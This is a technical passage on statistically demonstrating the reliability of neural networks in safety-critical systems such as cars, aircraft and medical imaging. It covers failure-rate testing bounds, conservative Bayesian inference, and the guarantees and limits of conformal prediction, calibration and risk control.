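For flight software, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made no allowance for harmless errors and treated any wrong output as a system failure. If P is the tolerable probability of failure over t hours and the system processes K inputs an hour, the permitted failure probability per input is

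p = −ln(1 − P) / (K × t)

For a target of one failure per billion 10-hour missions, at ten inputs a second, *p* is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. No image classifier comes close to that, so a network in such a system needs safeguards that make *a* very small.

### How much testing a limit requires

Sicking and colleagues start with technical checks, such as how the estimator handles invalid inputs and how long it takes. They then test its average quality over the whole intended range of conditions. Methods that fail these tests are rejected. Since good averages can hide failures, the developer also examines the images with the worst estimates, varies one property at a time (such as a pedestrian's distance), tests dangerous scenes compiled by experts, and runs automatic searches for inputs on which the estimate is poor.

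These tests can reveal weaknesses, but showing that r is below one in 20,000 also takes a large random sample of the signs that the car will meet. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, an error-free run would happen less than 5% of the time. To show an error rate below 0.005%, the sign classifier must read 60,000 signs without a confident misreading. The standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 images each, so a perfect result on either would only show a rate below 0.03%, six times the target. Repeated frames of the same sign add little evidence. If 60,000 frames show only 2,000 different signs, the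 bound is closer to 3 in 2,000. Making the same claim about snowy signs requires the same result on 60,000 snowy signs.

For the sign classifier this is expensive but possible. It becomes impractical when the network's errors lead directly to disaster and the target is one failure in a billion hours, a figure common in civil aviation. The rule then requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one vehicle. A million cars driving continuously could do it in about four months, but that would expose the public to the risk before the test could rule it out.

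Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for one failure of a system that fails once in a billion 10-hour missions. With one test unit, the expected wait is over a million years, and with 10,000 units it is 114 years. They also considered extrapolating from the falling failure rate as developers remove bugs. For one program whose failure data they analysed, this extrapolation predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

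Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first complete a billion failure-free hours. Even at the target rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so Littlewood and Strigini did not regard the target as absurd.

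The same difficulty arises for road vehicles, even when the target is the much higher failure rate of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles could support a claim about them if the cars caused none.

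A network can process stored images much faster than a car can collect them, but someone still has to record the images in realistic conditions and label them. Simulation removes that limit. However, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, once simulated testing becomes very extensive, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the outputs can be trusted. For a sign classifier, the developer would also have to show that simulated snow affects the network in the same way as real snow.

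### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The 3/n rule ignores everything the developer knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people often pick a distribution for mathematical convenience and so add assumptions they cannot justify. When a test produces few failures or none, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

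Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at or below ε". Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the test, and reports that worst case. Let θ be the prior confidence that the system meets the engineering goal ε, and let p be the less demanding limit that the assessor wants to prove. After n trials without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the rate is at or below p is

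θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Under the worst distribution, the system is either exactly at the goal ε or just above the limit p, which makes good and bad systems as hard as possible to tell apart.

For the sign classifier, p is one in 20,000. If the engineering goal is ten times stricter, at one in 200,000, the formula gives the following numbers of error-free signs needed for 95% confidence.

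| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Error-free signs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 65,000 |
| 80% | about 35,000 |
| 90% | about 17,000 |

The 3/n rule gave a test size of 60,000, although "95% confidence" has a different meaning there. Strong earlier evidence therefore reduces the test size by almost three quarters, while weak evidence does not reduce it.

A single confident misreading raises the total number of signs required by Zhao and colleagues' theorem from 35,000 to about 200,000, assuming 80% prior confidence and that no classifier could do better than one error in 100 million signs. In the worst case, a classifier that meets its goal would almost never make an error, so one error is strong evidence that this classifier does not meet it.

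The method's usefulness depends on the evidence behind the 80%. For a simple emergency-stop system, engineers can base the figure on conventional verification and the record of similar products. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, by Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), proposes building the prior confidence for a deep network from evidence gathered during its design, training and verification. The framework assumes independent inputs, a fixed network and an unchanging mix of conditions. The paper also lists dividing a system's target between a network and its backup as an open problem, since a difficult input can make both fail. For now, an assessor would struggle to defend a figure as high as 80% for a large image classifier.

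Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, even with prior evidence. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, an assessor who is already 90% confident that it is ten times better than that would still need about 830 million failure-free hours. The method is most useful for moderate limits such as one in 20,000, which can apply to a network when other safeguards catch most of its errors.

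Even then, the records must show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes, and whose failures are false alarms and missed alarms. They show that if the log doesn't distinguish between the two, an apparently cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A developer should therefore log which of Henne and colleagues' four outcomes occurred in each case. This can be difficult after an intervention, because a safe stop does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also caution that successive decisions may be linked, so the assumption of independent trials is only approximate.

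If a target remains out of reach, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. The operator can keep the system out of service, deploy it while admitting that confidence in its safety is limited, or set a lower target for its early years. They regard choosing a lower target as a political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence cannot settle.

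## What a guarantee can promise and what it cannot

In this field, a guarantee is a theorem that a procedure's uncertainty estimates have a stated property if certain assumptions hold, however good or bad the network is. Many of these theorems are distribution-free, meaning they hold for any data distribution. Most still assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and test examples carries no information.

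Guarantees that sound alike can differ greatly. "Right 90% of the time" may mean 90% of all images, 90% of foggy images, or 90% on average over many hypothetical repetitions of the calibration. Haußmann and colleagues point out that the meaning of a coverage statement depends on what one treats as random. The table lists the main choices.

| Guarantee | Plain reading | Main assumptions | A use it suits |
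|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | The sets contain the right answer for 90% of inputs on average | Exchangeable data | Sorting scans of similar difficulty |
| High-probability coverage | This particular calibration gives 90% coverage, barring a 5% chance of bad luck | Independent draws from one distribution | A product calibrated once and sold in many copies |
| Group coverage | 90% in fog, 90% at night, and so on | Exchangeable data, groups named in advance | Known hazards |
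| Coverage at each input | 90% for this patient | Strong assumptions about the distribution | Decisions about one person |
| Calibrated probabilities | Of answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right | Independent draws, scores sorted into bins | Weighing risks against costs |
| Bound on expected loss | The average cost of errors stays below a limit | Exchangeable data, a bounded loss | Errors of unequal seriousness |
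| Low confidence far from the data | Confidence is low on inputs very unlike the training data | A particular kind of model, a meaningful distance | Rejecting unfamiliar inputs |
| Gaussian overbound | Large errors are no more common than under a stated bell curve | Independent error sources, conditions on their shape | Adding up navigation errors |

### Coverage on average and for one calibration

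Let X be an input, Y its true answer, C(X) the prediction set and α the error rate that the user accepts. Marginal coverage is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction achieves this with any network and any number n of calibration examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) adds that, if no scores are tied, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration images and α = 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and 90.2%. A poor network does not reduce coverage, but it makes the prediction sets too large to be useful.

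As with the foggy signs, a good average can hide failures in a small group. Suppose a car reads 10,000 speed-limit signs, of which 500 are covered in snow. Its prediction sets contain the right limit for only 250 of the snowy signs (50%) and for 8,750 of the other 9,500 (92.1%), which is still 90% overall. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simplest kind of conformal set tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often.

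Marginal coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but a carmaker draws only one and installs the resulting threshold in every car. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that if the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage from one set of n calibration examples follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 1 point with 999.

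A developer who wants protection from an unlucky draw can ask for high-probability coverage. If D is the calibration set and δ the accepted chance of bad luck, the requirement is

P( P(Y ∉ C(X) | D) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The remedy is to set a slightly higher coverage target. For 90% coverage with δ = 5%, the Beta formula gives a target of about 91.5% with 999 calibration examples and 95% with 99. For a product that is calibrated only once, this guarantee is nearly always preferable to the marginal one.

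Training-conditional coverage requires independent draws, not just exchangeability, and calibration data that played no part in training. Full conformal prediction, which uses the same examples for training and calibration, keeps marginal coverage but can lose training-conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which coverage is close to perfect on most data sets and zero on nearly one in ten. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies the case where the input distribution also changes.

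### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like her, and a driver one for the sign now in view:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every input x

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for every distribution when inputs vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method does guarantee 90% coverage at each input, and let x be any image and y any label. Suppose also that the distribution changes slightly, so that one time in a million the camera records exactly x and the true label is y. The method must still have 90% coverage at x, so its set for x must include y at least 90% of the time. But a calibration set of 1,000 images has at most a 0.1% chance of containing this rare case. The method therefore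 almost always receives the same data as it would under the original distribution, so it must include y at least 89.9% of the time there too. Because the case can be made arbitrarily rare, the method must include every label, however absurd, at least 90% of the time under the original distribution.

The same reasoning applies to every label. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, the sets would have to contain nearly 39 labels on average. For a numerical prediction, the expected length of the interval is infinite. A method that ignored the data and returned every possible answer 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, would do just as well. The theorem shows that the sets are uninformative for every continuous distribution of inputs, so even a clever method cannot give narrow sets for simple distributions and wide ones only for awkward distributions.

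Coverage can be guaranteed at each input value if the input takes only a few values, such as five weather codes. The number of possible digital images is also finite, but a new image would almost never appear in the calibration data. The method that works for weather codes returns every label for a value missing from the calibration data, so it doesn't help with images.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude method meets it by aiming for 99.5% marginal coverage. Even if all the failures fall in one group with 10% of the cases, the failure rate in that group is 0.5%/10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better. If prediction errors follow a bell curve,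 the interval must be at least 5.6 standard deviations wide, compared with 3.9 for ordinary 95% coverage.

A guarantee that holds for every group requires wide intervals. Since no two inputs are exactly alike, someone who has seen the answers can always define a group made up of the inputs with surprising ones. To cover all such groups, a method has to routinely include surprising answers in its intervals.

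The groups therefore have to be limited in advance. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If this number is small compared with the number of examples, useful intervals are possible. If it exceeds about twice the number of examples, no method that relies only on exchangeability improves on the crude one. Grouping inputs by similarity can exceed this limit. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the collection of all balls in a space of that many dimensions has a VC dimension of 3,073. A data set of 1,500 images would be too small to improve on the crude method if the groups of similar images were defined as these balls.

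### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Group coverage replaces the single input x with a list of groups:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G on the list

In the simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, the developer divides the data into groups that do not overlap and calculates a separate threshold for each. Each group needs at least nine examples of its own for a coverage target of 90%, and at least 19,999 for an error rate of one in 20,000. In a group with fewer, the prediction sets contain every label.

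The true answer can also define the groups. The guarantee might then be that at least 90% of the signs that really show 30 get a set that includes 30. Such a guarantee suits a pedestrian detector, where the main concern is how often the set omits a person who is there.

Real hazards overlap, however, since fog also occurs at night. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to handle this, starting from another way of writing coverage at every input. Let 1{Y ∈ C(X)} be one if the set contains the answer and zero if not. Coverage of exactly 1 − α at every input is then equivalent to

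E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f

The function f gives some inputs more weight than others. Nobody can satisfy the equation for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues satisfy it for a chosen family. Their theorem covers both groups and a family of distribution shifts. A constant f gives marginal coverage, and an f that is one in fog and zero elsewhere gives coverage in fog. An f that rises gradually with rainfall gives coverage for a fleet that moves to a rainier country, provided that the same image still has the same chance of each label.

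Their method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input. It fits this threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile where ordinary regression estimates an average. For each candidate answer, the fit includes the new input with the score it would have if that answer were true. The new input thereby has the same status as the calibration examples, and the guarantee follows from this symmetry. For m groups,

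1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(G))

The lower limit always holds, but the upper one requires scores that vary continuously. Suppose the list has 20 groups and fog makes up 5% of the data. With 9,999 calibration examples, coverage in fog lies between 90% and 94%. With 1,999, the upper limit is 110%, so the formula no longer rules out sets that contain nearly every possible answer. Adding groups without adding data may therefore make the sets larger. If the family has one more adjustable weight than there are calibration examples, the method returns every possible answer. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% coverage in each group.

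An older approach leaves the new input out of the regression. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, its coverage was noticeably too low once the number of weights reached 5% to 10% of the number of examples. But its theory concerns the calibration set actually drawn, while Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee is an average over calibration sets. For very flexible families of f, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to the regression. Coverage is then no longer exactly 90%, but the method can estimate it for each weighting.

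The main weakness is that someone has to choose the groups. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which compares this method with its own, argues that the relevant family of shifts is typically unknown and that the larger sets may be less useful in practice. The first objection matters less for cars, whose engineers know that fog, darkness and snow cause trouble, than for a hospital that doesn't know how its patients differ from those in the calibration data. Even for cars, 90% coverage in fog and 90% at night do not guarantee 90% on foggy nights, so the developer has to list foggy nights as a separate group.

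*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the label, such as pedestrians at night. Its error bound holds with high probability for the calibration set actually drawn, but it shrinks only with the square root of m/n, while Gibbs and colleagues' excess shrinks with m/n. For m = 20 groups and n = 10,000 examples, these ratios are 4.5% and 0.2%, before further factors that include the size of the group. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) relaxes the target differently, by limiting an average of the coverage errors across inputs. Both methods give up coverage at each single input, so neither contradicts the impossibility result.

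### Calibrated probabilities need bins

Many decisions call for a probability, because the driver or doctor has to weigh the chance of an error against its cost. Let f(X) be the network's confidence, and let Y now be one if its answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Perfect calibration is

E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every confidence a

With finite data, a realistic goal is for the confidence to be within a margin ε of the true frequency, except with a small probability α. This margin should shrink towards zero as calibration data increases. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that temperature scaling, like any other one-to-one correction of the scores, cannot guarantee this shrinkage for every distribution.

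The reason is again that a developer cannot tell two cases apart from the data. If confidence varies continuously, almost every image has a different score, so the calibration data contain at most one label per score. In the first case, every answer has a 50% chance of being right. In the second, the score completely determines whether the answer is right, but even neighbouring scores switch erratically between always right and always wrong. A calibration set of any realistic size looks the same in both cases. In the second case the true frequencies are all 0 or 1, so a valid margin has to reach 0 or 1. The margin must then be just as wide in the first case, where the true frequency is always 50%. Gupta and colleagues show that 2ε must be at least 0.5 − α for some distribution. If α is 10%, the margin cannot fall below 20 percentage points, however much data the developer collects.

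Guo and colleagues' measurements showed that temperature scaling can work well, but no distribution-free theorem extends their result to another network or kind of image. A developer also cannot certify the result afterwards. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any always-valid upper limit on the calibration error of a continuous score is nearly always at least as large as the average distance between the score and the outcome. For a perfectly calibrated network with confidences close to 90%, that distance is about 18 percentage points, even though the calibration error is zero.

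Binning avoids the problem because many images share each score. The developer divides the range of confidence into K bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of calibration answers in that bin that were right. In principle the guarantee allows a countably infinite number of distinct scores, but practical methods use a finite number. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the average calibration error after binning is at most √(K/2n) in expectation, where n is the number of calibration examples. With ten bins, the bound is 7.1 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1 point for 50,000. Binning also loses detail, since a clear sign and a slightly blurred one may get the same confidence.

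Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes many examples. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that holds for all bins at once. With ten bins and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the top bin would need about 384,000 examples, all classified correctly, to bring the bound down to one error in 20,000. The 3/n rule needs only 60,000 for a single bin fixed in advance, so it is the better choice if the car uses only the top bin.

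Venn–Abers prediction reports an interval of probabilities and assumes only that the data are exchangeable. It fits a rising step function from scores to frequencies twice, once as if the new answer were right and once as if it were wrong, and uses the two results as the ends of the interval. One of the two is perfectly calibrated, but the user does not know which. This hardly matters when the interval is narrow, such as 0.93 to 0.95, but a wide interval, such as 0.4 to 0.9, is a warning that the probability is poorly determined.

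### Expected loss and unfamiliar inputs

Coverage treats every miss alike, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend risk control when mistakes have different costs. The developer chooses a loss L, for example the share of a tumour that lies outside the outlined area, and requires

E[ L(C(X), Y) ] ≤ α

Marginal coverage is the special case of this guarantee in which the loss is one for a miss and zero otherwise. The usual version assumes exchangeable data and a bounded loss that cannot rise as the prediction sets grow. This guarantee comes closest to the requirement on a network's confident errors. If the loss is one when the classifier's confidence is above its threshold and its prediction is wrong, and zero otherwise, the expected loss is the remaining error rate. But the guarantee limits only the average loss, so a 1% limit on missed tumour tissue allows missing 1% of the tumour on every scan,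 or missing the whole tumour on one scan in 100 and nothing on the others.

None of these guarantees applies to an input of a kind that the calibration data did not contain, because such an input breaks the assumption of exchangeability. A different type of theorem addresses it directly. For a classifier with K classes, it has the form

confidence(x) ≤ 1/K + ε whenever x is further than r from the training data

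With 43 kinds of sign, 1/K is 2.3%, so the network's confidence would be close to that of a random guess. Such proofs exist for certain models, and they apply only to inputs that are far from the training data by the model's own measure of distance. Most uncertainty methods have no such property. Haußmann and colleagues note that whether the reported uncertainty rises on shifted data depends on the method.

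### Error bounds that survive addition

An aircraft's satellite receiver has several sources of error, including signal delays in the ionosphere and lower atmosphere, and reflections from buildings. The position error depends on their sum, but adding the prediction intervals for the individual errors does not always give an interval that covers the sum equally often. Suppose two independent errors are each zero 95% of the time and 100 metres otherwise. An interval containing only zero covers each error 95% of the time, but it covers their sum only about 90% of the time.

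A safe alternative is to divide the permitted failure rate among the sources, but this can make the combined interval much wider than necessary. For example, suppose ten independent errors are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Dividing a 5% failure rate equally among them gives each error a 99.5% interval of ±2.8 metres, and the ten intervals add up to ±28 metres. The sum of the errors is also normally distributed, so ±6.2 metres would be enough to cover it 95% of the time.

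Aviation engineers therefore use Gaussian overbounds. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard definition. Let F(x) be the probability that the real error is at most x, and let B(x) be the same probability under a chosen bell curve. The bell curve is an overbound if

F(x) ≤ B(x) wherever F(x) ≤ ½, and F(x) ≥ B(x) wherever F(x) ≥ ½

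An overbound is a bell curve with at least as much probability in both tails as the real error has. If the errors are independent and each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the sum of the bell curves is an overbound for the sum of the errors. Variances add, so three overbounds with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 2 metres combine into one with a standard deviation of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 metres. The combined error therefore exceeds 16 metres less than once in ten million cases.

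Real errors are often lopsided, especially those from reflections in cities. Jason Rife's paired overbounding handles them with two bell curves, one for each tail. Its strict inequalities cannot hold everywhere for recorded data, because the recorded probability is zero beyond the largest error, while the tail of a bell curve never quite reaches zero. Juan Blanch's two-step method relaxes the inequalities by a small factor of 1 + ε, and these factors multiply when errors from several sources are added. With ε = 0.01 and ten sources, the bound on the tail probability grows by about 10%.

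These classical bounds use one bell curve for all conditions, so it has to be wide enough for the worst conditions in the city. Liu and colleagues train a neural network to choose the mean and standard deviation from the context, such as the satellite positions and the surroundings. The training loss penalises unnecessary width and any violation of the overbound at a fixed list of percentiles. In experiments on errors from the ionosphere, the lower atmosphere and reflections, the bounds were tighter than those from traditional methods and remained conservative.

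The proof establishes the overbound only at the listed percentiles. Under three regularity assumptions, it extends to the values between them, within a limited range. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an overbound that held in every context would also give an interval with coverage at every input, which is impossible without assumptions when the context varies continuously. Adding errors together also requires them to be independent, but a single disturbance in the ionosphere can affect the signals from several satellites at once. An engineer who adopts a learned overbound would have to defend the regularity and independence assumptions, especially for the extreme errors beyond the last listed percentile, where aviation's strictest limits apply.

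## Conformal prediction and risk control, step by step

Conformal prediction needs only exchangeable data, whereas an overbound needs assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. An engineer can add conformal prediction to a trained network with a few lines of code. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. The version most people use today, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. It splits the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration.

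### The algorithm

The developer starts with a trained network, n calibration examples and an acceptable error rate α.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the label y fits the input x badly. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax probability of y.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each calibration example.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
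4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose there are nine calibration signs and α is 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.90, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62, so a prediction set contains every speed limit with a probability of at least 38%. For the half-covered sign, the five-member ensemble gave probabilities of 54% for 30, 40% for 50 and 6% for 80. The prediction set is therefore {30, 50}, and a cautious car would drive at 30. A clear sign with a 97% probability for one limit gets a set containing only that limit.

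The calibration examples must not be used in training. A network has already learned the labels of its training images, so their scores would be lower than those of new images. The threshold would then be too low, and the prediction sets would omit the true label too often.

### Why coverage follows from ranks

The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at most q. Nobody knows this score when the car reads the sign, but the proof uses only its rank.

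Place the new sign's score among the nine calibration scores and assume there are no ties. Under exchangeability, every order of the ten scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is below the eighth-smallest calibration score if it is among the lowest eight of the ten, which has a probability of 8/10. In general,

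P(new score ≤ q) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties can only increase the coverage.

The new example is also why the rank uses n + 1. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 10%, the 900th-smallest score would give coverage of 900/1,001, or 89.9%, just short of the target. The formula selects the 901st, which gives 90.01%.

The proof requires the new sign to be exchangeable with the calibration signs, so it does not apply if the calibration data come from summer and the car drives in winter. It does not depend on the network's accuracy, the meaning of the score or the distribution of the images.

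### Scores for labels and for numbers

The proof works for any score, so the choice of score affects only which labels enter the set and how large it is. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in applying the method.

The simple softmax score gives the smallest sets on average, but its sets can be too small for hard inputs. Suppose a badly blurred sign gets probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. With the 38% cut-off from the example above, the prediction set contains only one label, even though the network is close to guessing.

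Adaptive prediction sets address this by using the probabilities of all the labels. The method sorts the labels from most to least likely, and the score is the sum of their probabilities down to and including the true label. After calibration, it builds a set for a new sign by adding labels in the same order until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.93, the clear sign still gets one label, the half-covered sign gets two (54% + 40% = 94%), and the blurred sign gets all three. The size of the set now reflects the difficulty of the image, although the method still cannot guarantee coverage for each individual image.

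For numerical predictions, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. This score gives an interval of the same width for every image, which is too wide for a pedestrian at 5 metres and probably too narrow for one at 80 metres.

Conformalized quantile regression gives intervals of varying width. The developer trains a network to predict two percentiles of the distance, such as the 5th and the 95th. For the 95th percentile, the training loss is 0.95 for each metre by which the true distance exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each metre by which it falls short. An underestimate adds 19 times as much to the loss as an overestimate of the same size, so the average loss is lowest when only 5% of true distances exceed the prediction.

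The network's percentiles may be wrong, so the developer calibrates them. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the predicted interval, counted as negative if the value lies inside. If the calibrated threshold is 0.6 metres, an interval of 18 to 22 metres becomes 17.4 to 22.6. If the threshold is negative, the original intervals were too wide, and the method shrinks them.

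The third option uses an uncertainty estimate u(x) the developer already has, such as the spread of an ensemble or of Monte Carlo dropout samples. The score is the error divided by that estimate, |y − f(x)| / u(x), and the interval is f(x) ± q·u(x). If the ensemble's spread is consistently half as large as it should be, calibration doubles q to compensate. Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer quantile regression, because a standard deviation or similar number may not be proportional to the percentile the user wants. But the third option is easier to add to an existing system, because many machine-learning libraries already supply such estimates.

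### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The rank argument gives the coverage averaged over all possible calibration sets. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores vary continuously, the share of future scores that lie below each calibration score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage from one particular calibration set is the k-th smallest of these n shares, so it follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

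With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 10%, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. More than 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, but nearly half give less than 90%. With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score and the distribution is Beta(90, 10).

A developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use a higher rank. With n calibration examples, the probability that rank k gives less than 90% coverage equals the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and a 90% success probability is at least k. The developer therefore picks the lowest k for which this probability is at most 5%, which is 916 for 1,000 examples and 95 for 99 examples.

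| Calibration examples | Usual rank for 90% | Standard deviation of coverage | One calibration set in 20 gives less than | Rank for 95% confidence in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 84.7% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.95 points | 88.4% | 916 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 0.30 points | 89.5% | 9,050 |

The higher rank makes the sets only slightly larger with 1,000 examples, but noticeably larger with 99. With fewer than 29 examples, even the largest score is not a high enough threshold.

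*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to aircraft engineering. Engineers train networks to replace slow simulations, such as those of air pressure on an aircraft's surface. They want separate error estimates for each region of the aircraft, but the simulations may be too slow to supply many examples for some regions. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, about 10% of ordinary conformal predictors have coverage below 86%.

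In the proposed method, the user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the software finds the lowest rank that satisfies both. With 100 examples, a minimum coverage of 90% and a confidence level of 95%, the rank rises from 91 to 96. If the errors follow a bell curve, this widens the intervals by about a fifth. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence level if the intervals become too wide to be useful.

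The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives essentially the same correction, so the proposal mainly contributes open software and two calculations. One gives the minimum coverage of an existing predictor, and the other gives the number of examples that a new predictor needs. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check one formula, which sets the probability of falling below the minimum coverage to 95%, although the stated guarantee requires at most 5%.

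### The smallest error rate a data set can support

The rank k must not exceed n, or the list contains no such score. This requires

α ≥ 1 / (n + 1)

With 1,000 calibration examples, conformal prediction can return an informative set only if the target error rate α is at least 1 in 1,001. For any smaller α, it can keep its guarantee only by returning every possible label.

| Error rate α | Fewest examples for an informative set | Fewest examples for 95% confidence |
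|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 19,999 | about 60,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

The last column agrees with the 3/n rule for error-free tests because both rest on the same calculation. Conformal prediction therefore still needs many examples to show that errors are rare. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which is reasonable for a 90% target but far too few for a network whose errors could cause an accident.

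Very low error rates also require nearly perfect labels. With 999,999 examples and a target of one in a million, the threshold is the largest of their scores. Suppose an annotator labels one clear 30 sign as 80, and the network correctly gives 80 a probability of 0.01%. The threshold is then at least 0.9999, so every prediction set includes every label with a probability of 0.01% or more. The guarantee still holds for labels made in the same way, mistakes included, but the sets may be too large to use.

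### Conformal risk control for missed tumour pixels

A network that outlines a tumour on a scan classifies hundreds of thousands of pixels, so requiring every one to be right would be too strict. A common loss in medical imaging is therefore the share of the tumour that the outline misses. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) uses this loss.

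Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal method to such losses. The network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the tumour, and the outline includes every pixel with a probability of at least 1 − λ. Raising λ makes the outline larger, so the missed share can only fall or stay the same. For each value of λ, the developer calculates R(λ), the average missed share over the n calibration scans, and then chooses the smallest λ for which

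n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the outline misses the whole tumour. The second term corrects for the finite sample by treating the next scan as if it had the largest possible loss. With 1,000 calibration scans and a target of 10%, the average share of the tumour missed on those scans must be at most 9.91%.

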